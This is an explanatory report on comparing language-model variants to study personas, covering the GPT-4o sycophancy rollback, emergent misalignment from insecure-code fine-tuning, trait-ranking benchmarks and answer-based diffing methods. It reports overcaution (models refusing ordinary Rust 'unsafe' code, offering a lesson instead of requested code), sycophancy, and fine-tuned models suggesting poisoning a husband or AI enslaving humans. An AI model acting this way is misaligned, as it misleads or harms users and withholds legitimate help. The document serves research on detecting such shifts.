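# Analysing language model personas by comparing model variants

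## Personas, traits and what a comparison of models can show

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Users often describe chatbots as they would a person, calling them flattering, cautious, curt or sometimes hostile. Researchers use the word "persona" for the character that a model's behaviour fits. One way to study a persona is to find what differs between two variants of a model and ask whether the difference amounts to a change of character. This is called model diffing.

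Such a change reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished a day later. The new version showed marked sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what pleases them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, staff edited the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

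OpenAI had tested the new version at some length before the launch. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some in-house testers said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update on the basis of the favourable results. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including an added training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first and shorter statement, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither post reports a trial that removed one change at a time, so the diagnosis remains an informed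 guess.

### Personas, training stages and checkpoints

A trait is one lasting tendency, such as sycophancy or conscientiousness, and a persona is a character that several traits describe. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines a persona as a consistent set of tendencies across responses, and keeps it apart from the system prompt that may have called it up. The paper also turns the idea into a quantity. Write θ for the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), c for the system prompt, x for the situation that a user presents, and s_p(x, y) for a score of how strongly an answer y shows persona p. The model's expression of p is the average score over the answers it might give:

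$$E_p(\theta; c, x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)}\,[\,s_p(x, y)\,]$$

Here π_θ is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to each possible answer. A fair comparison of two variants changes θ and holds c and x fixed. Changing c alone can also change behaviour, as OpenAI's Sunday-night repair did when it improved the model's behaviour without changing θ. The comparison also needs more than one x. If the score is high for questions about poetry and low everywhere else, the model has a habit specific to poetry rather than a general trait.

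Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on example conversations with good answers written by people or other models. In preference training, people compare or rate answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the kind they prefer more likely. Reinforcement learning is a broader technique in which the model writes an answer, a reward signal scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Preference training and reinforcement learning overlap, since the reward may come from people's preferences. OpenAI describes a single reinforcement learning phase that mixes rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer.

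Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It produces a chat model, whose default helpful character is the Assistant persona. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training, so a base model and its chat model are two checkpoints far apart in training. The relationship between two releases of GPT-4o is less clear, because each major update involved new post-training. They may have been trained separately from the same base model rather than saved at earlier and later points of one run.

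### Answers, activations and weights

Researchers can compare variants in three places, the first of which is their answers. Anyone with access to two chatbots can ask both the same questions and score the replies, often with a language model called an LLM judge. This method needs no access to the models' internals, but it misses whatever the questions and scoring don't bring out, as OpenAI's launch tests did.

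The second place is the activations, the numbers that a model computes for each token as it processes text. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives the example of a model processing "Michael Jordan plays". At "Jordan", the model combines what it has computed for the two names and retrieves associated facts, and at "plays" it uses those facts to predict "basketball". The activations at each token form a long list of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space of many dimensions. A direction in that space may represent a concept, and the point's position along that direction gives the concept's strength at that token.

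Suppose, as a toy example, that a model's activations are two numbers, (3, 1), and the direction (1, 0) stands for flattery. The reading for flattery is then 3. Steering means adding or subtracting a direction while the model runs. Adding the flattery direction twice changes the activations to (5, 1), and the model continues computing from there. If its answers become more flattering, the direction helps cause flattery rather than only correlating with it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* calls a direction of this kind a persona vector when it stands for a character trait.

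Real activations contain thousands of numbers, most of which a reader can't interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites them as a few active units out of a large dictionary. Each unit, or latent, has its own direction. On the basketball sentence, it might activate one latent for the athlete and one for the sport and leave nearly all the others at zero. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI use a sparse autoencoder for their form of model diffing. They run the same prompts through a model before and after extra training, rank the latents by how much their average activity rose, and then steer with the top ones to see which change the model's behaviour. Steering too strongly makes answers incoherent, so they limit its strength to keep such answers at or below 10%. One of the latents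 they found, which they label "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect.

The weights are the third place to compare two variants. Subtracting one variant's weights from the other's gives a complete record of what training changed, and sometimes that change is already stored in a small separate file called an adapter. This record is the hardest of the three to read because it is a very large set of unlabelled numbers.

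### One character out of many, or a bundle of habits

None of this settles whether a model has a character to find. The most developed argument that it does is in *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, because text is full of people whose next words depend on what they know and want. In one of their examples, a base model continues a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, for a job reference. The model makes David a secret rival for the job who writes a lukewarm letter. In their view, post-training selects one of the model's many characters, the Assistant, and refines it.

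The theory predicts that training a model to give a particular answer to a prompt will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. Marks and colleagues cite a model trained to use archaic bird names that later said the United States has 38 states, as though it were speaking from the nineteenth century.

In its strictest form, the idea is close to Bayes' rule. Each example multiplies the odds between two candidate characters by how many times more likely one is than the other to give that answer. In an invented case, the odds that the character is a malicious programmer rather than a competent one start at 1 to 99, and the malicious programmer is twice as likely to write any given piece of insecure code. After ten independent examples of such code, the odds are 1,024 to 99, or about 10 to 1 in favour of malice. This would explain how a little data could change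 a model's character a lot. Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict form is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

In one test, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, an unfinished message from a human user who was tossing a coin. Heads would lead to a task that the Assistant tends to prefer, and tails would lead to one that it tends to avoid. The model completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model typically stayed near even odds. The Assistant's preferences had affected text in the user's voice, which should not happen if the model purely simulates separate characters.

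They also describe one way the theory could mislead an observer. For example, a model might be able to simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Training then teaches the model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It may do so by simulating a version of Alice who lies, or by switching to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The answers would look the same, but only the first case involves a dishonest character.

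The opposing view is that "persona" may be only a convenient label for loosely related habits. *The Personality Illusion* (Anandkumar and colleagues, 2025) found that the traits models report about themselves do not reliably predict their behaviour in tasks. Telling a model to adopt a persona shifted its self-reports in the intended direction but had little or inconsistent effect on its behaviour. This seems to undermine the personality questionnaire as a method more than the idea of a persona, since a questionnaire is only one narrow situation among many. But it does put the burden of proof on anyone who infers a trait from a model's self-description.

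*Concrete Research Ideas on AI Personas* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2026) uses the concept of a persona but lists its definition as an open problem. It treats a persona as stable when a model keeps the same propensities in unfamiliar contexts. It also raises the possibility that training on data from inconsistent sources leaves "shards", which are dispositions that work against each other. A model with such shards would have traits of a sort, but they would not belong to a single character.

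### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, produced the result that made these questions pressing. They had earlier trained models on examples of risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of $100 to a certain $50. The models then described their own decision-making as "bold" and "risk-seeking", although the data contained no such words. Unlike in *The Personality Illusion*, the models' self-descriptions matched their training. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the researchers next assembled 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the answer contains a security flaw that nobody points out. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on these examples.

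The tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. It rated the security of its code at 15 on a scale from 1 to 100, and its own alignment with human values at 40. It refused to give a napalm recipe but gave unexpectedly harmful answers to harmless questions. When a user said she was tired of her husband, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze, and when asked for philosophical thoughts, it proposed that AIs should enslave humans. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

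Several comparisons narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests gave malicious answers to innocuous questions much less often than models trained on insecure code, so the loss of refusals does not fully explain the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes two further controls from Betley's paper. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The second control is more informative because changing the user's request was enough to remove the effect. The persona selection model predicts this result, since writing insecure code for someone who asked for it is not a sign of malice.

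Giordani nevertheless interprets the result as the erosion of earlier training. He compared three variants of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model: the base model, the chat model, and the chat model after training on insecure code. He took one of the malicious answers, a wish to kill dangerous humans, and computed how probable each variant made it. The chat model gave it a much lower probability than the base model and the insecure-code model, which gave it similarly high probabilities, as if the extra training had simply undone the post-training.

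The two readings are more similar than they look, because under the persona selection model a base model already contains malicious characters. Finding that the insecure-code model was more malicious than its base model across many questions would distinguish them. One example answer cannot show that, though Giordani says the pattern holds across datasets. Wang and colleagues complicate the erosion account with a version of GPT-4o that never had safety training. It showed no general misalignment at first but became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, so a lack of safety training is not enough to produce the hostile answers.

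The resulting character may not be coherent. Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, told Quanta Magazine that the models sometimes give a nice answer and sometimes a malicious one. "They're not coherent," he said. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, gave no malicious answers unless the researchers asked it for code. Researchers at Imperial College London later trained models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice instead of code. Those models were more coherent and gave malicious answers 40% of the time, so the code data probably caused some of the inconsistency.

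### Five tests for a trait

A real difference between two variants is not necessarily a trait. This report uses the following five tests to assess the cases below, though no single paper proposes them as a set.

1. The difference holds on unseen prompts. Anyone who scores enough traits on enough questions will find some gap by chance, and a gap between 20% on selected questions and 5.9% on a larger set shows how much the choice of questions matters.

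2. It is absent from a control pair, meaning two variants that differ by similar training without the ingredient under suspicion. The educational version of the insecure-code data is a good model. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 had no published equivalent.

3. Changing the internal quantity changes the behaviour. If a direction stands for hostility, adding it to the original model should produce hostile answers and subtracting it from the altered model should reduce them. A direction that merely rises along with the behaviour could be a by-product of training.

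4. It spans unrelated situations. A model that writes insecure code and is otherwise unchanged has acquired a habit of coding. Advice about husbands and opinions about AI are far enough from code to count.

5. It survives rewording, long conversations, new training seeds and later checkpoints. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, and Wang and colleagues trained each of their fine-tuned variants of GPT-4o with three. Later checkpoints are a harsher demand. In the same study, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused, so a tendency can meet the other four conditions in one saved copy of a model and be gone from the next.

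## Scoring models on a fixed list of traits

A simple way to compare chatbots' characters is to fix a list of trait words in advance and measure how readily each model takes on each trait. Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, did this for nine chat models and 144 words, from "structured" and "patient" to "mystical" and "foolish". The list and most of the method come from Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, who needed a way to measure personas they had trained into models.

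### From pairs of words to a ranking

Each trial starts with a system prompt that offers the model two traits from the list. The prompt tells the model to pick one and answer that way throughout the conversation, without stating or justifying its choice. A user's request follows. Maiya and colleagues drew their requests at random from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A second model, GLM-4.5 Air, then judges which of the two traits the answer shows. Suppose the traits are "structured" and "poetic" and the user wants to know how to plant a tree. A numbered list of steps would count as a win for "structured", and a meditation on roots and seasons as a win for "poetic".

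Elo scores turn these wins and losses into a ranking. The system comes from chess, where it estimates players' strength from their results. If traits A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the standard formulas for A's expected chance of winning and for its new score are

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}, \qquad R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

where S_A is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, and K sets how far one result can move a score. Krishna and colleagues don't state their K, so take 32, a common value in chess. Let "structured" stand at 1,100 and "poetic" at 900. The expected chance of a win for "structured" is then 0.76. If the judge finds the answer poetic, "structured" loses 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and drops to 1,076, while "poetic" rises to 924. The expected result, a win for "structured", would have moved each score by only 8 points.

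One trait gains the points the other loses, so the average score stays at the neutral value of 1,000. The scores therefore only show how strong each trait is relative to the same model's other traits. If all of a model's traits became stronger by the same amount, its scores would not change.

Each model went through 10,256 trials, slightly fewer than the 10,296 possible pairs of 144 trait words. Each trait therefore appeared in about 142 trials, which gives its win rate a chance error of about four percentage points. Where many traits have similar scores, an error of that size can move one of them several places in the ranking.

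### Nine models, one professional manner

The nine models were GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Qwen3 VL 235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4 Fast, Kimi K2 Thinking, Ministral 14B and Trinity-Mini. Their rankings were similar. The rank correlation between two models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders, averaged 0.76 across the 36 pairs. It was highest for Claude and GPT-5.1, at 0.91, and lowest for Qwen and Trinity, at 0.64. Words such as "structured", "systematic" and "precise" ranked near the top for most models, and "foolish" and "sycophantic" ranked in the bottom 15 for all nine.

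Krishna and colleagues then sorted the traits by average rank and measured how far the models differed on each.

| Average rank of trait | Typical spread of ranks across models (standard deviation) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 9.2 | structured, systematic, precise |
| 21–50 | 18.5 | technical, elaborate, confident |
| 51–100 | 22.5 | reflective, decisive, verbose |
| 100–144 | 15.7 | excitable, passionate, competitive |

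They conclude that models agree on which traits to express and which to avoid, and that their personalities lie in the traits ranked in between. Part of this pattern results from averaging ranks. A trait can only average fifth place if nearly every model ranks it high, whereas a trait that averages seventieth may be seventieth in every model, or first in some and last in others. They also take the larger spread at the bottom than at the top as evidence that training amplifies traits better than it suppresses them. But the top band holds 20 traits and the bottom band 45, and the average spread over the top 50 traits is 14.8, close to that of the bottom band.

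The list also contains many near-synonyms ("systematic", "structured", "methodical", "logical", "rational"), so a single shared preference for orderly answers is counted several times. The agreement is probably real, but it involves fewer than 144 separate traits.

Some differences, such as the spreads of 36.8 places for "poetic" and 31.1 for "playful", are too large to put down to chance. To compare model families, Krishna and colleagues grouped 15 words as Assistant traits and 17 as Creative traits. Every model scored higher on the Assistant traits, but Grok, Qwen and Ministral scored close to the neutral 1,000 on the Creative traits, while GPT-5.1 averaged 757. Under the standard formula, a trait at 757 would beat a neutral trait about one time in five.

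It is less clear that the first three models are more creative. Their scores also cluster more tightly around 1,000 across the whole list, and the two tendencies are strongly correlated (0.87). A model that chose between the words almost at random, or whose answers were too unclear for the judge to tell which word it had chosen, would produce the same result, because its Creative traits would rise towards 1,000 and its Assistant traits would fall towards it. Scoring each model twice would show how much of this is noise, but the paper reports no repeat scores.

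The comparison closest to model diffing is between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which Krishna and colleagues think very likely share a base model. If so, the differences come from later training. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, "poetic" fell from 29th place to 124th, "patient" rose from 79th to 17th, and "structured" rose from ninth to first. The overall correlation between the two models was 0.83, lower than that between GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a rival company's model of about the same age.

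### Asking the model about itself

Krishna and colleagues chose this indirect procedure partly to avoid personality questionnaires written for people. Most of these measure the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model rates statements such as "Is talkative" or "Worries a lot" from 1 to 5, and its ratings are combined into a score for each trait. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) found that asking the same questions in three equivalent ways gave significantly different scores for the same model.

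Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, examined the problem with over two million responses from models of 1 billion to 671 billion parameters. They put the statements in 250 orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each statement. For most experiments they used temperature 0, which minimises randomness in the model's choice of words, so the variation came mainly from order or phrasing. Even models above 400 billion parameters showed standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architectural basis for consistent behaviour.

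That conclusion seems too strong for the reported standard deviation. A model that answers 5 nine times out of ten and 4 the tenth time has a standard deviation of 0.3. A Big Five score also averages about nine statements, which reduces the variation if the errors are independent. For large models, the result is a good reason to repeat a questionnaire in many orders, but it doesn't rule out a stable underlying trait.

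The other findings are harder to dismiss. Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation made the 19 models below 50 billion parameters much more variable, but the four larger ones less variable. Paraphrasing made those four more variable. Letting a model reason step by step before answering generally increased the variation in a test that included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Rewriting the statements to suit a chatbot, so that "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects", did not help.

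*CAPE* (2025) reports the opposite effect, with earlier answers making later ones more consistent, and attributes this to the model following the earlier answers as examples. If so, consistent questionnaire answers may show only that a model copies its first few. The GPT models in that study were robust to question order, while Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B were sensitive to it.

*The Personality Illusion* found, in 12 chat models, that a stable score could still fail to predict behaviour. Anandkumar and colleagues gave each model questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation, then tasks adapted from psychology. One task measured risk-taking by having the model decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. To measure sycophancy, they had the model answer a moral dilemma, then showed it the same dilemma with a user's conflicting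 opinion and recorded whether it changed its answer. Other tasks covered social bias and honesty about its own confidence. They ran each task under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and repetition.

Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction found in human studies, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

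The results for single models need some care because they come from regressions within one model over the 27 settings, which can detect little when the model's questionnaire answers barely vary. That doesn't fully explain the lack of consistent links, since analyses that pooled several models also found few. The largest models did somewhat better. The predicted direction held in 64% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, though only the Qwen figure was clearly above chance. These models are now old and the study excluded reasoning models, so the gap may have narrowed since.

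Two studies from 2026 suggest that a model's scores can still be repeatable without being accurate, although both assign the model a character instead of testing its default one. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, models played patients and filled in a clinical questionnaire. In 30% of the combinations of question and condition, the score was identical in all 50 runs, yet the simulated patients tended to score as more ill than the published cases they were based on. *Stable Personas* compared models' self-reports with observers' ratings. Between the sixth and eighteenth turns of a conversation, self-reports from models with a strongly marked persona rose by 0.20 points on average, while observers' ratings of how strongly the models showed that persona fell by between 2.7 and 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described it.

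### When two principles conflict

A model's character may be easier to see when it has to sacrifice one value for another. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) created many such cases in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, a study of model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, sampled 150,000 pairs, and had other models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, for example, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

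Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and a second step placed every model's answer on that scale. Disagreement on a request is the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever of the two values gives the larger figure. Zhang and colleagues kept requests with a disagreement of 1.5 or above, so a request would just qualify if six models scored 6 and the other six scored 3. More than 70,000 of about 300,000 distinct requests showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

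On those contested requests, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, Gemini and Grok more often expressed emotional depth, and OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and technical excellence. When a user with an assignment due the next day wanted a short sorting function, three older Claude models offered a lesson instead of the code. Other values varied between models without a clear division between companies. For example, some models expressed "business effectiveness" 4.5 times as often as others.

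These differences seem to conflict with the similar rankings in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, but the two studies sampled different things. Krishna and colleagues used word pairs in which one word was mostly the obvious professional choice. Zhang and colleagues selected the requests on which models disagreed, then had Claude 4 Opus name the values that each model expressed distinctively. Both steps emphasise differences, so the results can't show how different the models would seem to an ordinary user.

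Some of the disagreement between models also comes from the rules they are meant to follow. Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. The judges found a possible violation by all five in 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and in 5.1% of requests where the models disagreed strongly with each other. The specification contains conflicting principles, such as assuming good intentions and withholding risky information, and two models may resolve the same conflict differently without having different characters. Any two of the three judges agreed on about 70% of the answers, so their findings are uncertain too.

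### Small models as stand-ins

To save money, Krishna and colleagues mostly tested cheaper models from each family, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. They justify this by citing research that found similar capabilities and errors across different sizes of model within a family. But that research concerns what models can do, and there is direct evidence that character varies with size. When Tosato and colleagues gave models questionnaires, larger models scored higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism.

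Zhang and colleagues also found 10,160 requests on which GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini disagreed strongly, and 9,245 on which Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet did. In one case, larger models refused and smaller ones complied when a user asked for code using Rust's "unsafe" types, an ordinary feature of the language. These counts come from hundreds of thousands of requests designed to provoke disagreement, and a separate safety filter on Claude 4 Opus accounts for many of its refusals on biology. The counts don't show that Haiku is a bad substitute for Opus on the traits "poetic" or "patient". But researchers would need to test the larger model before treating the ranking for Claude Haiku 4.5 as a description of Claude in general.

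### Trait scores in system cards

Developers have begun to score successive models in the system cards released with them. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 compares it with Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on an automated behavioural audit, in which AI systems put a model through simulated situations and score its conduct. Anthropic calls Opus 5 its most aligned model so far on this audit. In the contents list of an Anthropic system card, "Character traits" has its own heading within the audit, next to headings for misleading users and cooperating with misuse.

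*Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third party's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, lists three positive traits: being good for the user, respecting the user's autonomy, and creative mastery. Scores for the first range from 7.1 to 7.9, and Mythos Preview scores highest on all three. The summary also lists warmth and "character drift". Unlike Elo scores, scores like these can rise for every trait at once, so they are better suited to tracking one developer's models over time. They are less useful for comparing developers, because the developer chooses the traits and runs the test.

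### Traits that the list leaves out

Scoring every model on the same words makes large changes easy to see. The fall of "poetic" from 29th place to 124th is too large to be chance error. But the 144 words don't include "honest", "deceptive", "malicious" or "manipulative", so no word on the list would describe what changed in the model that learned to write insecure code and then suggested poisoned muffins. "Arrogant" or "fierce" might rise a little instead.

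Adding the missing words might not be enough, because the test depends on a model picking a trait by name. All nine models avoided "sycophantic", yet Krishna and colleagues describe excessive flattery as a problem the main developers still struggle with. A model can flatter its users and still choose "precise" when given both words in a system prompt.

Scoring on a fixed list can also miss rare behaviour. On the larger set of questions, the insecure-code model gave malicious answers 5.9% of the time. Even if "malicious" were on the list and every such answer turned a loss into a win, the model's win rate on that trait would rise by about six percentage points, not far above the chance error of about four.

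## Comparing two models through their answers

With a predefined list of traits, researchers can only find changes they thought to look for. Several research groups instead have a language model read pairs of answers from two models and propose differences. However, almost any two sets of answers differ somehow, and most of the differences have little to do with character.

### VibeCheck

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method of this kind. It defines a "vibe" as an axis, such as formal to friendly, along which a reader can rank two answers to the same prompt. GPT-4o reads a small random sample of prompts with both models' answers, five at a time, and lists axes on which the answers differ. It then condenses the lists to the axes that came up most often. Two other models, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-70b, judge which answer ranks higher on each axis. Each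 judge sees every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and a verdict that depends on the order counts as a tie.

These verdicts give each axis a separability score. Write ν(p) = 1 if model A's answer to prompt p is higher on the axis than model B's, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the two are level. Over a set D of prompts, the score is

$$\text{sep}(\nu) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} \nu(p)$$

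If model A is friendlier than model B on 50 of 100 prompts, less friendly on 20 and equally friendly on 30, its friendliness score is (50 − 20)/100, or 0.3. Dunlap and colleagues drop axes that barely separate the models and axes on which the judges seldom agree. They then train a simple classifier to predict from the remaining scores which model wrote which answer, show GPT-4o the pairs the classifier got wrong, and ask it for new axes. After three to five rounds, new axes stop helping much.

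The main test compared Llama-3-70b with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. Llama was about as popular as the other two, although it did worse on standard tests of knowledge. Its answers were friendlier and funnier, used more examples and bold type, and commented less on ethics. They also contained "I", "we" and "you" three times as often. The ten best axes correctly identified the model in 80% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten general axes that GPT-4o listed in advance did so in 72%. Either set predicted users' votes only about 60% of the time.

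The 80% result shows that the models differ reliably, but models can be told apart without having distinct characters. Dunlap and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with Llama-405b on maths problems that both had solved correctly. Five axes identified the model 97% of the time, more reliably than friendliness and humour had. The clearest difference was that Llama put its working under headings such as "Step 1".

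Dunlap and colleagues tested VibeCheck on answers by people and by GPT-3.5 that 200 annotators had already compared. It found most of what the annotators had observed but missed that GPT-3.5 may invent facts, perhaps because GPT-4o is poor at detecting a weakness it shares. Running VibeCheck again on the same models can also produce different axes.

### Two ways to turn answers into hypotheses

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods on the same data. Two models each answer 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, once per prompt. Both methods then produce hypotheses of the form "model A does X more than model B".

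Their first pipeline is a descendant of VibeCheck and relies on a language model to describe what it reads:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each prompt with both answers and lists the differences, such as "Model A is more verbose".
2. A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that remarks about verbosity count as the same kind of remark whichever model they concern. It converts each remark into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and groups the remarks whose numbers are close.
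3. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarises each group as one hypothesis that new data could contradict.
4. The program restores the names and counts them. The hypothesis goes to the model named in most of the group's remarks, and Kempf and colleagues discard the group if that majority is below 65%.

The other pipeline, from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), uses a sparse autoencoder. Jiang and colleagues run the models' answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and apply the autoencoder to Llama's activations, whereas researchers normally apply one to the model they are studying. The autoencoder's dictionary has 65,536 latents, most of which have a short label such as "mentions of dogs". The latents describe the text of the answers, not the computations inside the models that wrote them.

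The program counts a latent as present in an answer if its activation is above zero on any token. If a latent is present in 300 of 1,000 answers from model A and 100 of 1,000 from model B, the difference is 20 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash relabels the latents with the largest differences, using examples of text that does and doesn't activate them, and summarises them as hypotheses.

Jiang and colleagues gave the reader only the answers. Kempf and colleagues changed only this step, giving the reader the prompt as well, because the meaning of an answer like "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was "Should I help my friend?" or "Should I hurt my friend?" They still recorded activations only on the answer.

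Taking the highest activation makes a latent more likely to count as present in longer answers. Suppose a latent has a 0.5% chance of activating on any token, in either model's text. If activations are independent across tokens, it will be present in about 29% of answers that are 68 tokens long and 92% of answers that are 496 tokens long. These lengths are close to the two models' averages in one of Kempf and colleagues' comparisons. The method would then report a large difference between the models, even though the latent activates at the same rate per token in both.

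### Frequency and accuracy

Jiang and colleagues reported finding larger differences with sparse autoencoders than with methods based on a language model alone, at one-eighth to one-half the cost. They measured each difference by how much more often a judge found a behaviour in one model's answers than in the other's. Kempf and colleagues object that this measure mixes how often a behaviour appears with how reliably it identifies the right model.

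They separate the two with 500 further prompts that played no part in forming the hypotheses. A judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, sees a hypothesis, a prompt and both answers in random order. It decides which answer fits the hypothesis better, or that neither does, without knowing which model the hypothesis names. Write J(h, t_i) = 1 if its choice for case t_i agrees with hypothesis h, −1 if it picks the other model, and 0 if it picks neither. For n cases,

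$$f(h) = \frac{|\{i : J(h,t_i) \neq 0\}|}{n}, \qquad \text{acc}(h) = \frac{|\{i : J(h,t_i) = 1\}|}{|\{i : J(h,t_i) \neq 0\}|}$$

Frequency (f) is the share of cases in which the judge finds the behaviour at all. Accuracy (acc) is how often, in those cases, the judge finds more of the behaviour in the predicted model, so guessing would give 50%. The older kind of measure, the share of correct verdicts minus the share of wrong ones, equals f × (2 × acc − 1).

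Kempf and colleagues give an example with 500 cases. One behaviour appears in 50 of them, always in the predicted model, so its frequency is 10% and its accuracy 100%. Another appears in all 500 but points to the predicted model in only 275, so its frequency is 100% and its accuracy 55%. The older measure is 0.1 for both, since 50/500 and (275 − 225)/500 are equal. But the first behaviour could be a rare and serious fault, while the second is a difference nobody would notice in a single conversation.

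The judge's instructions affect the frequencies. The judge must apply four tie-breaking rules before it may answer "neither", which pushes it to choose even when two answers are close. A comparative hypothesis such as "gives shorter answers" therefore gets a verdict on nearly every prompt, while "gives dangerous advice" gets a verdict only when at least one answer contains dangerous advice. Frequencies for these two kinds of hypothesis are not directly comparable.

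By these measures, the two pipelines performed about equally well. They differed most clearly in how abstract their hypotheses were. Three other language models rated this from 1 (about single words or symbols) to 5 (about general behaviour). Hypotheses from the language-model pipeline averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 in the three comparisons, while hypotheses from the sparse autoencoder averaged between 2.4 and 3.5. The language-model pipeline therefore looks better suited to finding traits, which are abstract descriptions. But the ratings only measure how general a hypothesis is, and a model can write a general hypothesis about a narrow difference.

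### A fine-tuned Qwen

Kempf and colleagues tested both pipelines on a pair of models with a known difference, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a copy that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice to produce emergent misalignment. Both pipelines detected the copy's harmful behaviour, along with many other differences.

| Pipeline | The fine-tuned model… | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
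| Language model | gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Language model | gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Language model | states false or unsupported information | 71.3% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | gives counter-intuitive or harmful advice as a simple or overconfident solution | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful acts | 91.1% | 9.0% |

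A frequency of 3.4% is 17 prompts out of 500. The judge picked the fine-tuned model all 17 times, which would happen by chance about once in 131,000 attempts, so the difference is almost certainly real. The 100% accuracy is less certain, because a judge with a true accuracy of 80% to 85% could still occasionally get all 17 right. The frequency is low partly because many common chatbot requests, such as for a poem or a translation, give little opening for dangerous advice. Questions about money or health would probably have produced a higher frequency.

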